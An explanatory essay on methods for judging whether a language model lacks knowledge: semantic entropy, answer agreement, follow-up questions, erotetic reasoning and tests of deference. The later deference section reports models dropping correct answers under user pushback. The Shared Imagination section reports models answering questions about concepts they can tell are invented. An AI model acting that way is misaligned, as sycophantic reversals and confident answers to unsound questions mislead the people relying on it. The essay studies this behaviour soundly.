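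Even a perfect classifier can sort answers into too many groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked when BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered 1998 in some replies and 1 October 1998 in others. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. If the asker only wants the year, all the replies belong in one group.

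Answers to open questions often agree without each entailing the other. "The west fell because it lost the taxes of North Africa" entails "The west fell because it lost revenue", but the second does not entail the first. Ten good explanations of Rome's fall could easily form ten groups, the largest spread that ten replies can have. The assessor should decide beforehand what counts as the same explanation, for example the same main cause.

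Errors in grouping replies also affect how well the spread can be estimated. A program that compares pairs of replies may confuse some meanings more often than others. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows mathematically that, when replies can have three possible meanings, the pattern of these errors changes how fast the best possible estimate improves with more replies. This holds even when the probability of each error is known. Earlier analyses assumed that the program was equally likely to confuse any two meanings.

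### Semantic entropy

The usual measure of spread is semantic entropy. If p_c is the share of replies that fall in group c, then

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, summed over every group c

H is 0 when all the replies mean the same thing. For K groups, its maximum is ln K, reached when the groups are equally common. The natural logarithm gives H in nats. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

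Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy because ordinary entropy treats differences in wording as uncertainty. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counting these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

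They tested it on trivia questions with OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, which answered each question ten times. The ten replies formed 1.89 groups on average when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. They measured how well entropy predicted errors with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless measure and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy scored 0.83, though counting the groups did nearly as well, at 0.79. Semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures made the replies more varied but less accurate.

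Farquhar and colleagues applied the measure to six models and five sets of questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for a method that estimates the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. They also described a version that performed about as well and needs only the number of replies in each group, so an assessor can use it on a commercial model that does not reveal its probabilities.

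They wanted to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change from run to run. They say the method doesn't help with errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats.

They also adapted the method to long answers, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. Resampling a sentence did not work, because the samples might differ only in which fact came next, such as the person's family or profession. So they broke each biography into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the spread of the model's answers to each question. An assessor can do the same with an open question. After getting ten different accounts of Rome's fall, the assessor can ask repeatedly, as separate questions, when the Vandals took Carthage and whether the western army depended on African taxes. If the answers to each question are steady,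 the accounts differed because they included different facts.

### What later evaluations found

The results have been much weaker on questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Spread detects uncertainty, but models learn these misconceptions from human writing and repeat them with confidence, so their wrong answers vary little. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better, scoring between 0.77 and 0.92.

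Repeated sampling can still reveal uncertainty that token probabilities don't show. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. The correct answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. That was above the threshold of 1.343 bits, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly.

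The paper reports that small models typically give each token a probability above 0.999, and five draws from such a distribution would almost always match. The samples in the example must therefore have come from different settings or a different prompt than the original reply. The comparison shows that the model's confidence was fragile, but not that its probabilities and samples were inconsistent under the same conditions.

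Other evaluations suggest that spread depends partly on the question. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) used a related measure, the entropy of a model's probabilities over the points of a rating scale. When models judged whether statements were causal, their probabilities were spread widely across the scale for "Students who study more tend to get better grades", which may or may not be a causal claim. By contrast, a small model had low entropy when it misclassified the word "bug" in a software context. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) compared semantic entropy with human graders' disagreement about 2,750 student responses. The two were related, but how strongly varied considerably between subjects. A model's spread is weak evidence of ignorance when competent people also disagree about the answer.

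### When the model that knows has the larger spread

Two invented examples show how far entropy can mislead. In the first, a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. In the second, another model responds to "Name a European capital" ten times.

| | Capital of Australia | Name a European capital |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Sydney 7, Canberra 2, Melbourne 1 | Paris 2, Rome 2, Lisbon 2, Vienna 2, Oslo 2 |
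| Group shares | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 each |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 nats | 1.61 nats |
| Share of replies that resolve the question | 0.2 | 1 |

For the first model, H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. For the second, H = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. The second model is never wrong, yet its entropy is twice as high. The small-model study's threshold of 1.343 bits is 0.93 nats, so a system using that threshold would have accepted the first model's answer about Australia and flagged the second model's answer about Europe.

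Entropy also doesn't depend on which group is correct. If the first model had replied "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once, H would still be 0.80, but r would be 0.7 instead of 0.2.

The published results look better than this because the researchers mostly used questions with one correct reply. When replies to such a question differ in meaning, some of them must be wrong, which isn't true of questions with several correct replies.

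### Separating ignorance from many good answers

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing information, and aleatoric when it is inherent in what the model is predicting. A fair coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, since knowing more about past tosses does not help predict the next one. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. If that is right, semantic entropy does not directly measure ignorance, and an assessor needs a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

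The most reliable way is to check each group against the conditions for an answer. This gives r directly, and it also divides the entropy into three parts:

H = H(r) + r × H(correct) + (1 − r) × H(incorrect)

H(r) is the entropy of the split between correct and incorrect replies, H(correct) is the entropy among the correct replies, and H(incorrect) is the entropy among the incorrect ones. Only the H(correct) term comes from the question having several good answers.

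Suppose a third model names Paris, Rome, Lisbon, Zurich and Istanbul twice each. Its entropy is again 1.61, but Zurich and Istanbul are not capitals, so r is 0.6. The middle term is 0.6 × ln 3 ≈ 0.66. The remaining 0.95 involves mistakes. For the model that named five real capitals, the middle term accounts for all 1.61.

These terms are useful for diagnosis, but the verdict should rest on r, since a steady wrong answer makes all three of them zero.

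Checking the groups of answers requires someone who can recognize a correct one. Without such a person, an assessor can first try clarifying the question. A model asked "When did England last win a major football tournament?" might reply "1966" five times and "2025" five times, for an entropy of 0.69. The men's team won the World Cup in 1966, and the women's team won the European Championship in 2025. If the spread disappears once the assessor specifies the team, it came from the question's ambiguity. If the model still gives several years when asked about the men's team, the remaining spread comes from ignorance.

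*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) automates part of this. A language model writes clarifications of a question, and the method merges those that express the same interpretation, then measures the spread of the interpretations instead of the answers. In one comparison, just counting the clarifications detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.62. Grouping them by numerical similarity raised this to 0.63 at best, grouping them by meaning raised it to 0.651, and accounting for how likely each interpretation was raised it to 0.670. The gains are consistent but small, and even the best version would often misclassify a question.

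Clarification also works only on underspecified questions. "Name a European capital" is already clear but has many correct answers, so the answers will vary however carefully the assessor words it.

Another proposal is to add an earlier answer to the prompt and see whether the distribution of the model's replies changes. The added answer should have no effect if the model knows the answer, but may change its replies if it is guessing. Suppose a model divides its replies evenly between Canberra and Sydney. When the assessor adds "One reply to this question was Sydney", it says "Sydney" 90% of the time, and when the added reply is "Canberra", it says "Canberra" 90% of the time. Mutual information measures how much the added reply helps us predict the model's next one. Here, adding a reply lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats. It would be zero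 if the model's replies stayed evenly divided whatever the assessor added.

When a question has many good answers, a shift in the model's replies is harder to interpret. A model that knows all five capitals in the example may take "One reply was Paris" as a request for a different capital and divide its replies among the other four. The mutual information is then ln 5 − ln 4 ≈ 0.22, although the model knows every answer it gives. Showing the model a false answer is more informative. If the assessor adds "One reply was Zurich" and the model starts naming Zurich, its knowledge of which cities are capitals was weak.

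Feedback has two other weaknesses. Some models go along with whatever a user suggests, even on questions they otherwise answer correctly, so a changed answer may reflect deference. A model can also be so confident in a wrong answer, such as Sydney, that it won't change it at all, so the assessor still has to check whether a stable answer is true.

Human answers can also serve as a baseline. *EgoIntent* (2026), a set of tests based on first-person video, reports how people answered 320 questions about what the person filming will do next. For 38.1% of the questions, the valid human answers all meant the same; for 32.8%, there were several plausible answers; and for 29.1%, most people could not answer reliably. On average, the three largest groups of answers covered 87.5% of the plausible ones. A model does not show ignorance by giving three predictions for a question on which people also give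 three. The baseline is useful mainly for deciding how much spread to expect, because a model could match the human spread and still give three answers that no person would accept.

### A study of semi-open questions

In *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, Wen, Tian and colleagues studied what GPT-4 knows when a question has many correct answers. They had a language model write 953 questions across 32 fields. One example is "Tell me a list of animals unique to Australia". Each had to have objective answers that do not keep changing.

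The researchers put each question to GPT-4 three times, showing it all its earlier answers and asking for more. They used this feedback only to draw out more answers, not to test whether the distribution changed. GPT-4 gave an average of 52 answers per question. The researchers assumed it would list its most confident answers first, so they examined the last quarter, about 13 per question. For the Australian animals, the red kangaroo is an early answer, while the echidna, which also lives in New Guinea, comes late.

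A language model with internet access then looked up each late answer and classed it as correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Separately, GPT-4 judged the same answers from memory. The main results were:

- 82.90% of the questions had at least one answer that was incorrect or unverifiable.
- 40.15% of the late answers were incorrect or unverifiable.
- GPT-4's own judgement differed from the online check for 28.47% of the late answers. (The paper's introduction gives 28.77%, and the figures in its table add up to 29.73%.)
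- For about 7% of the questions, GPT-4 said that it had no more answers to give. For the rest, it kept going.

The first figure sounds worse than it is, since a list of about 50 entries counts toward it if even one is wrong. The breakdown of the late answers is more informative. The check found 31.6% of them incorrect, and GPT-4 rejected about two thirds of those when asked about them one at a time. So a false entry in a list is not good evidence that the model believes it, since GPT-4 may have added it only because the researchers asked for more answers.

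Omissions are also unreliable evidence. To find answers that GPT-4 had missed, the researchers used LLaMA-2-13B, a much smaller open model. They steered it towards new answers by lowering the probability of the tokens that began the existing answers, and of closely related tokens. In a sample of 200 questions, its answers overlapped with GPT-4's by 32.6%, compared with 49.0% when they just asked it for more answers. LLaMA produced many correct answers that GPT-4 had left out. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about these, it accepted half, rejected about a third and said it could not verify the rest.

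On the mention-all reading, the study is good evidence that GPT-4 was often ignorant, because it could not give a full and accurate list even when pressed. The study is much weaker evidence on the mention-some reading, because the researchers deliberately looked at the answers in which GPT-4 was likely to be least confident. In addition, a language model did the online check, and an answer it couldn't verify might still be true. GPT-4 is now old, so the percentages matter less than the finding that a model can produce an answer without recognizing it, and vice versa.

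### Agreement without knowledge

A small spread is just as easy to misread. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had 13 language models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3) answer questions that no one could know the answer to. Each model invented multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, in 17 college subjects from mathematics to religion, and marked one of the four options as correct. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the sacred texts of the "Zorban faith".

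Each model wrote 20 direct questions per subject. It also wrote 20 context questions, each based on a textbook paragraph it had first made up about the concept. All 13 models then answered all 8,840 questions in new sessions, with the options shuffled and without seeing the paragraphs. Guessing would match the marked option 25% of the time.

| | Direct questions | Context questions |
|---|---|---|
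| Average match with the marked option, among questions answered | 54% | 86% |
| Share answered by Claude 3 Opus, which often declined | 44% | 87% |

For some pairs of models, the match on context questions reached 96%. The researchers also answered 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models, but only three people took part, all of them AI researchers.

Some of the agreement came from clues in the options. In most models' context questions, the marked option was the longest of the four more than half the time. But neither choosing the longest option nor choosing the one to which a model assigned the highest probability as a reply to the question alone would reach 86%. Models from before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or barely above chance. Recent models scored well even before their developers trained them to follow instructions. Zhou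 and colleagues therefore suspect that the agreement comes from the pretraining text, but they could not test this because many developers keep that text private.

These questions are unsound because the concepts in them are invented, so the models could have no information about the concepts except that they do not exist. To test whether the models had this information, the researchers added a fifth option, "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist." Models chose it less often for context questions than for direct ones. They identified invented concepts more accurately when asked outright whether a paragraph described a real concept. A model can therefore have the information that a question is unsound and still answer it.

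The experiment gives an assessor reason to doubt that agreement between models confirms an answer. If two strangers independently give the same date for a battle, their agreement is good evidence for the date because they are unlikely to have invented the same one, but two models that learned from similar text may well do so. On direct questions, models tended to do best when they or a model from the same family had written the question. Each model gave only its most probable answer to each question, so the experiment does not show how much its answers would vary over repeated samples. It also does not show whether models would agree as often without options to choose from. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may decline more of these questions.

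### Chatbots that change their answers

Studies of chatbots in public use have found both consistent errors and unstable answers. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false, repeated the identical prompt ten times, and compared the replies with the published results. They ran the test with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and with GPT-5 mini in 2025.

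| Replies to ten identical prompts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Some correct and some not | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| All ten wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |

HealthDay (2026) quoted a news release in which Cicek said that in several cases there were "five true, five false". Guessing would produce such a split, so it is good evidence that the model did not know the result. But in 2025, hypotheses that the model got wrong every time were slightly more common than those it answered inconsistently, and repeating the question would not reveal these consistent errors. The newer model was also inconsistent less often than the older one, but consistently wrong just as often.

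The 72.9% is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. Overall accuracy in 2025 was 80%, which the researchers adjust to 60% to allow for guessing between two options. But when the published study had not supported a hypothesis, the model was right only 16.4% of the time. For overall accuracy to reach 80%, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always replied "true" would therefore have been perfectly consistent and at least 76% accurate. Many of the model's consistent correct replies may come from a tendency to agree with the statement in the prompt.

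The researchers acknowledge that some of the steady errors may not be errors, because a published result can be wrong. They tested only one company's models in detail, and GPT-5 mini was already a small model when they used it.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined how chatbots' answers change from day to day. Staff asked the chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 questions by hand for consistency, factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. Many replies were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims that circulate about the most sensitive topics. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Outdated information was a more frequent problem.

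The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report on the findings, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team won the European Championship in both years, so these models probably had the facts about both wins but did not always use the later one. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

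One error came from a calculation. On 4 August, Gemini said that 12,210 people had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The figures and the subtraction were correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August, so Gemini failed to give a resolving answer. It could probably have found the mistake if someone had asked which dates the total covered.

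Asking a chatbot the same questions every day shows users how far they can rely on it, but the results are hard to use as evidence of ignorance. If Monday's answer differs from Sunday's, the cause may be random sampling, a model update, or a web search that returned different pages. The correct answer may also have changed, as it did when Burnham took office. An assessor can narrow the causes by asking each question several times on the same day, both with and without web search. If the replies vary within a day even without search, sampling alone could explain the change. If they are steady within each day but differ between days, the assessor should look for a change in the model or its sources, and date any verdict.

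## Checking an answer with further questions

Repeated sampling shows how often a model gives a good answer, but not whether the model can reason from that answer. Many books and web pages explain why the Western Roman Empire fell. A model may reproduce one of these explanations in every run and still be unable to answer questions about what follows from it.

### Why one good answer is weak evidence

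Examiners have the same problem with students who memorize, yet exams work reasonably well on people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write every haiku that way, so asking for the definition is enough to find the mistake. The paper calls a minimal set of questions that only someone who understands the concept could answer correctly a "keystone". A keystone is a valid test for language models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

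To find out whether they do, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of the examples they were shown, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they did not.

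These models are old, and newer ones may do better. An explanation of Rome's fall is also not a concept with fixed rules, but it does have implications, and a model that has only memorized the explanation may get those implications wrong.

### Four kinds of further question

An assessor can test an answer by asking about four things:

- **Implication:** what else should be true if the answer is true.
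- **Presupposition:** what the answer takes for granted. Someone who says that losing African taxes ruined the western army assumes that the west had been receiving those taxes, and so does someone who denies that losing them ruined the army.
- **Reason:** what evidence supports the answer.
- **Objection:** whether the answer survives a fact that seems to count against it.

Suppose two models both explain Rome's fall by saying that the Vandals took Carthage in 439, and that without African taxes the western government could not pay for its army. This reply met all four conditions for a good answer. The further questions separate the models:

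| Further question | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Implication: would later emperors have tried hard to retake Africa? | Yes. Majorian prepared a fleet in 460, and a larger expedition failed in 468. | No, because Africa brought in little money. |
| Presupposition: which government taxed Carthage before 439? | The western one. | The eastern one, in Constantinople. |
| Reason: what shows that the west was short of money for soldiers? | In about 444, Valentinian III conceded in a law that existing taxes could not feed and clothe the army. | The west could not pay its army after it lost Carthage. |
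| Objection: the west had already lost Britain and parts of Gaul. Why blame Carthage? | Those losses hurt, but African taxes were its best means of recovering from them. | That is right, so Carthage made no difference. |

The first model's answer is still sound after it partly concedes the objection, because the objection is true and compatible with the explanation. The second model's answer fails. The reason it gives only repeats the answer, and losing Africa could not have bankrupted the west if Africa brought in little money or paid its taxes to Constantinople.

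The second model would still not count as ignorant under the working definition, because its original reply resolves the question every time. One could even say it knows an answer, as a schoolchild may know from a textbook that the west fell for lack of money. The assessor therefore has to decide beforehand whether the test is about having an answer or being able to use it. If it is about using the answer, the assessor has to count a reply as resolving the question only if the model also passes the further questions.

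The pass mark should take into account how errors compound across questions. A model that handles each of the four kinds of question correctly 90% of the time, independently, will handle all four correctly only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The assessor should also sample the further questions repeatedly and include some that textbooks rarely ask, since a model can memorize a standard objection along with the standard reply. Questions about implications should stay within a step or two of the answer, because no real agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows.

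### Reasoning as answering questions

The philosopher Philipp Koralus has a theory of why further questions improve judgement. According to his erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat what they are told as a question with several alternative answers, and treat the next piece of information as an answer to it. This is efficient, but it can eliminate an alternative too early. Take two premises: "She is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic" and "She is quiet". It is tempting to conclude that she is clever. The theory explains the mistake as follows:

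1. The first premise sets up two alternatives, {quiet, clever} and {tall, athletic}.
2. The reasoner keeps the alternative that has most in common with the second premise. The first shares one statement with it and the second shares none, so the reasoner drops {tall, athletic}.
3. Only {quiet, clever} is left, so the reasoner concludes that she is clever.

But she could be tall, athletic and quiet. Asking "Is she quiet?" before using the second premise prevents the mistake, because it splits {tall, athletic} into {tall, athletic, quiet} and {tall, athletic, not quiet}. The second premise now matches {quiet, clever} and {tall, athletic, quiet} equally well, so the reasoner keeps both and no longer concludes that she is clever.

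Reversing the premises has the same effect. Suppose a reasoner starts with {quiet} and then learns that she is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic. The reasoner gets {quiet, clever} and {quiet, tall, athletic}, and has no reason to drop either.

A judgement is in erotetic equilibrium if further questions would not overturn it. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) state in *Humans in Humans Out* that the theory's processes guarantee an agent in equilibrium correct judgements by the standards of logic, probability and rational choice. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) requires that the judgement would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of questions the person took on, regardless of how many they have actually considered. Nobody could consider them all, so Koralus holds that reason seeks equilibrium only "weakly", which means at least responding to questions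 when they come up.

An assessor can use the four kinds of question to sample from that range. A judgement that collapses under them was not in equilibrium, but passing them is only evidence that it was. A judgement in equilibrium can still be false if its premises are false. For example, a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia might answer every further question consistently with that belief.

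### The test of 38 models

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used the theory to predict which mistakes language models would make. PyETR, a program that computes the theory's predictions, generated 400 problems by combining and altering simple patterns of inference. The researchers removed 17 that did not meet their conditions, leaving 383. For each remaining problem, the theory predicts a fallacious conclusion.

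The problems are set in 12 invented settings. In one, an alchemist reports that cosmic dust is transmuting and vital mercury is time-bending, or else that cosmic dust is immortality-granting and vital mercury is spirit-affecting. The alchemist also says that cosmic dust is immortality-granting, and asks what follows, if anything. The tempting reply is that vital mercury is spirit-affecting. The prompt also includes a warning that possibly nothing follows.

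The researchers scored each reply in three steps:

1. A small language model, which did not see the premises, translated the reply into PyETR's notation.
2. A logic program checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. If it did, the reply was correct.
3. If it did not, PyETR checked whether the theory predicted that conclusion. If so, the reply counted as a human-like fallacy.

A model's fallacy rate is the number of such fallacies divided by the number of its incorrect replies, so it describes what kind of mistakes the model makes, not how many.

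The first main result is that models with higher Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between replies, had higher fallacy rates (rank correlation 0.360, p = 0.0265). Elo score had almost no correlation with correctness (0.004). On average, the models were correct 40.6% of the time, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%.

For the second result, the researchers reversed the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference. Between 20% and 88% of each model's fallacies then became correct replies, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. People show a similar order effect, and the example of the quiet woman shows why the theory predicts one. Some replies may have changed only because of random sampling.

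The first result, a correlation of 0.360, is only moderate, and the researchers do not claim to know its cause. They suggest that stronger models may have learned from more human text that contains these fallacies. The test also selects problems on which the theory predicts an error, so its results are weak evidence of how well models reason in general. The scoring is lenient toward replies that just repeat a premise, which count as correct because they follow from the premises. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind current ones.

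The experiment shows that models draw conclusions that their information does not support, often in the way people do, and that the order of the information affects whether they do so. It is only indirect evidence about ignorance, because each prompt contains everything needed to answer it and a model that reasons wrongly about cosmic dust isn't missing a fact about it. A wrong answer to an implication question could also come from faulty reasoning, and an assessor may be able to remove the error by giving the background facts in a different order.

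### Questions that a serious answer has to face

Equilibrium depends on what counts as an appropriate range of questions. Historians have to explain why the eastern empire survived, but they don't have to refute the idea that an evil demon forged all their sources. Koralus uses the term "inquiry complex" for the structured set of questions that a community of inquirers expects a serious view to address. He notes that philosophers who disagree about the answers often agree on whether a piece of work is good, because they agree on which questions it should address.

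An inquiry complex doesn't require a settled answer, so it is useful for open questions. HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex*, a project page from the Oxford laboratory where Koralus works, notes that central questions in philosophy and at the frontier of science almost by definition have no settled answer. The laboratory has released Inquiry Chat, a program that takes a user through part of an inquiry complex and tracks their progress towards equilibrium. The program stores the questions as a graph, with background material for each. The first two graphs come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*.

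Koralus designed inquiry complexes to help people think for themselves, and compares the ideal system to a good tutor, who makes sure that a student does not just parrot a view. An assessor can reverse the roles and put the questions to the model. For Rome, the complex might include:

- Why did the east survive when the west did not?
- Why did the west recover from the crisis of the third century but not from that of the fifth?
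- Did civil wars let the invaders in, or did the invasions cause the civil wars?
- In what sense did the empire "fall", if Roman law and the Church continued?

A model that gives lost revenue as the cause and one that gives civil war can both pass if they answer these questions consistently and without factual errors. A model fails if its explanation does not hold up under questions about the east.

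This standard depends on someone deciding which community's questions count, and a community can overlook a question that later turns out to be important. Models may also learn the expected replies if the list of questions is public. The assessor should therefore collect questions from several historians who disagree with each other, and keep some private.

### What a model's own questions reveal

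An assessor can also look at the questions a model asks. Suppose a doctor asks which drug a patient with high blood pressure should take. A model that first asks whether the patient is pregnant has shown that it knows the answer depends on this. A model that immediately recommends lisinopril may not know that.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Each problem leaves out information, and the model can request one missing item per turn before it answers. Each problem also has a number k, the smallest number of items that is certain to settle the answer, whatever their values. For example, if the model knows only that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, k is 3, because the model may need to know whether the animal has gills,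 whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models.

On the logic problems, the models nearly always recognized that something was missing. They said that nothing was missing for only 0.6% of the problems. They were much worse at saying how much was missing or what it was:

- When two or more items were missing, the models gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.
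- No model picked out the exact set of missing items in more than 40% of problems with two missing, or 20% with three.
- Telling the models how many items were missing improved these results only modestly.

Models also often stopped asking before they had enough information. A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, such conversations ended with enough information at most five percentage points less often than those that began with a good question. In the medical problems, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually got everything it needed.

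The researchers recorded separately whether a model had obtained enough information and whether its final answer was right, because a model can guess correctly without it. They cite an earlier medical test in which a 30-billion-parameter model chose the correct answer in 60–70% of cases from the incomplete description alone.

These results concern information missing from the prompt rather than facts missing from the model. They are closer to evidence of second-order ignorance, since the models often failed to identify how much information was missing. But poor reasoning may explain part of the failure. Finding the smallest sufficient set requires working out what every combination of values would imply, which is harder than drawing one conclusion from given values.

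An assessor can apply the same method to an open question. For example, the assessor could prompt a model for the questions it would need answered to decide whether lost revenue or civil war did more to bring down the western empire, then compare them with the inquiry complex. If the model's questions include how much tax Africa paid and how much the civil wars cost, it can identify the facts the answer depends on, even if it can't settle the dispute.

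### Deference to the person asking

A model that abandons its explanation after an objection may be deferring to the user, in which case the change is poor evidence that the model had only memorized the explanation. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) criticizes the usual tests of deference because they can show whether a model yields but not why. Changing an answer is also not always a fault. *Pander Score* (2026) notes that nobody would accuse a patient of sycophancy for believing a doctor's diagnosis.

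Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured deference in eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a conversation in which the model had already answered, added one line of pushback from the user, and asked for the answer again. The control was identical except that it omitted the pushback, because models sometimes change an answer just from being asked twice.

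On 240 moral questions, nine of the ten models in the main analysis changed their verdicts under pushback more often when they had been undecided. The tenth, Claude Opus 5, did not give way even when it had been undecided. When the user mildly stated the opposite opinion, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where a model's own repeated answers had been divided than on those where they had all agreed. Giving way is therefore some evidence of uncertainty, but it is weak, because the models also gave up some verdicts on which their answers had been unanimous. The kind of pushback also mattered. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user fairly confidently stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user politely questioned the answer. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem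 and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

To separate deference from a response to evidence, an assessor can use the design that Guo and Cui (2026) describe in *BeliefScope*. They vary evidence and pressure independently. For Rome, the evidence could be an invented tax register, which the model is asked to treat as genuine, showing that Africa had paid the west almost nothing since 429. The pressure could be a user who says, "I teach Roman history, and I want you to drop this explanation." The control for the evidence is a register that doesn't bear on the question, and the control for the pressure is a teacher who expresses no preference. The table gives invented results for two models, as the share of replies that withdraw the explanation:

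| Evidence | Pressure | Model that follows evidence | Model that defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 10% |
| Yes | No | 60% | 15% |
| No | Yes | 20% | 70% |
| Yes | Yes | 70% | 75% |

The effect of evidence is the change from adding it, averaged over the cases with and without pressure. For the first model, this is ((60 − 10) + (70 − 20)) / 2 = 50 points, and for the second it is 5 points. The effect of pressure, calculated the same way, is 10 points for the first model and 60 for the second. The assessor should disregard the second model's withdrawals, because it would probably have withdrawn a well-understood explanation too.

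Guo and Cui tested only small open models, and the differences between models could change with the wording of the controls or the format of the reply. Telling a model to resist pressure sometimes made it shift its answer away from the one the user wanted, so an assessor should not rely on such an instruction as a control.

An answer may also survive an objection only because the model gave it first. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, yet gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. The assessor can test for this by presenting the answer and the objection in a new conversation as the views of two other people, and asking which is right. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a similar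 comparison, in which a model judges the same argument once as the person being persuaded and once as an observer. The assessor can also have the model write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the objection, as in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), and then check whether a revision responds to anything in that record.

### Weak reasoning instead of missing knowledge

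A model that fails an implication question may have all the relevant facts but not combine them correctly. Suppose it accepts that the Vandals took Carthage in 439 but says that the eastern treasury lost the most revenue as a result. It may not know which government taxed Carthage, or it may know this but draw the wrong conclusion.

The control is to supply the facts. Huang and colleagues did this with their logic problems, and the models answered correctly once they had all the missing values. For Carthage, the assessor tells the model that the city paid its taxes to the western government and repeats the question. In separate conversations, the assessor also asks for each fact on its own. The two checks together give four possible results:

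| | Correct once the facts are supplied | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives the facts when asked separately** | It has the facts but did not use them | Weak reasoning |
| **Does not give the facts** | Missing knowledge | Possibly both |

In the top left case, the assessor can repeat the original question and let the model reason step by step, since the model may have failed to recall something it knows. In the bottom right case, the assessor can't tell whether knowing the facts would have been enough.

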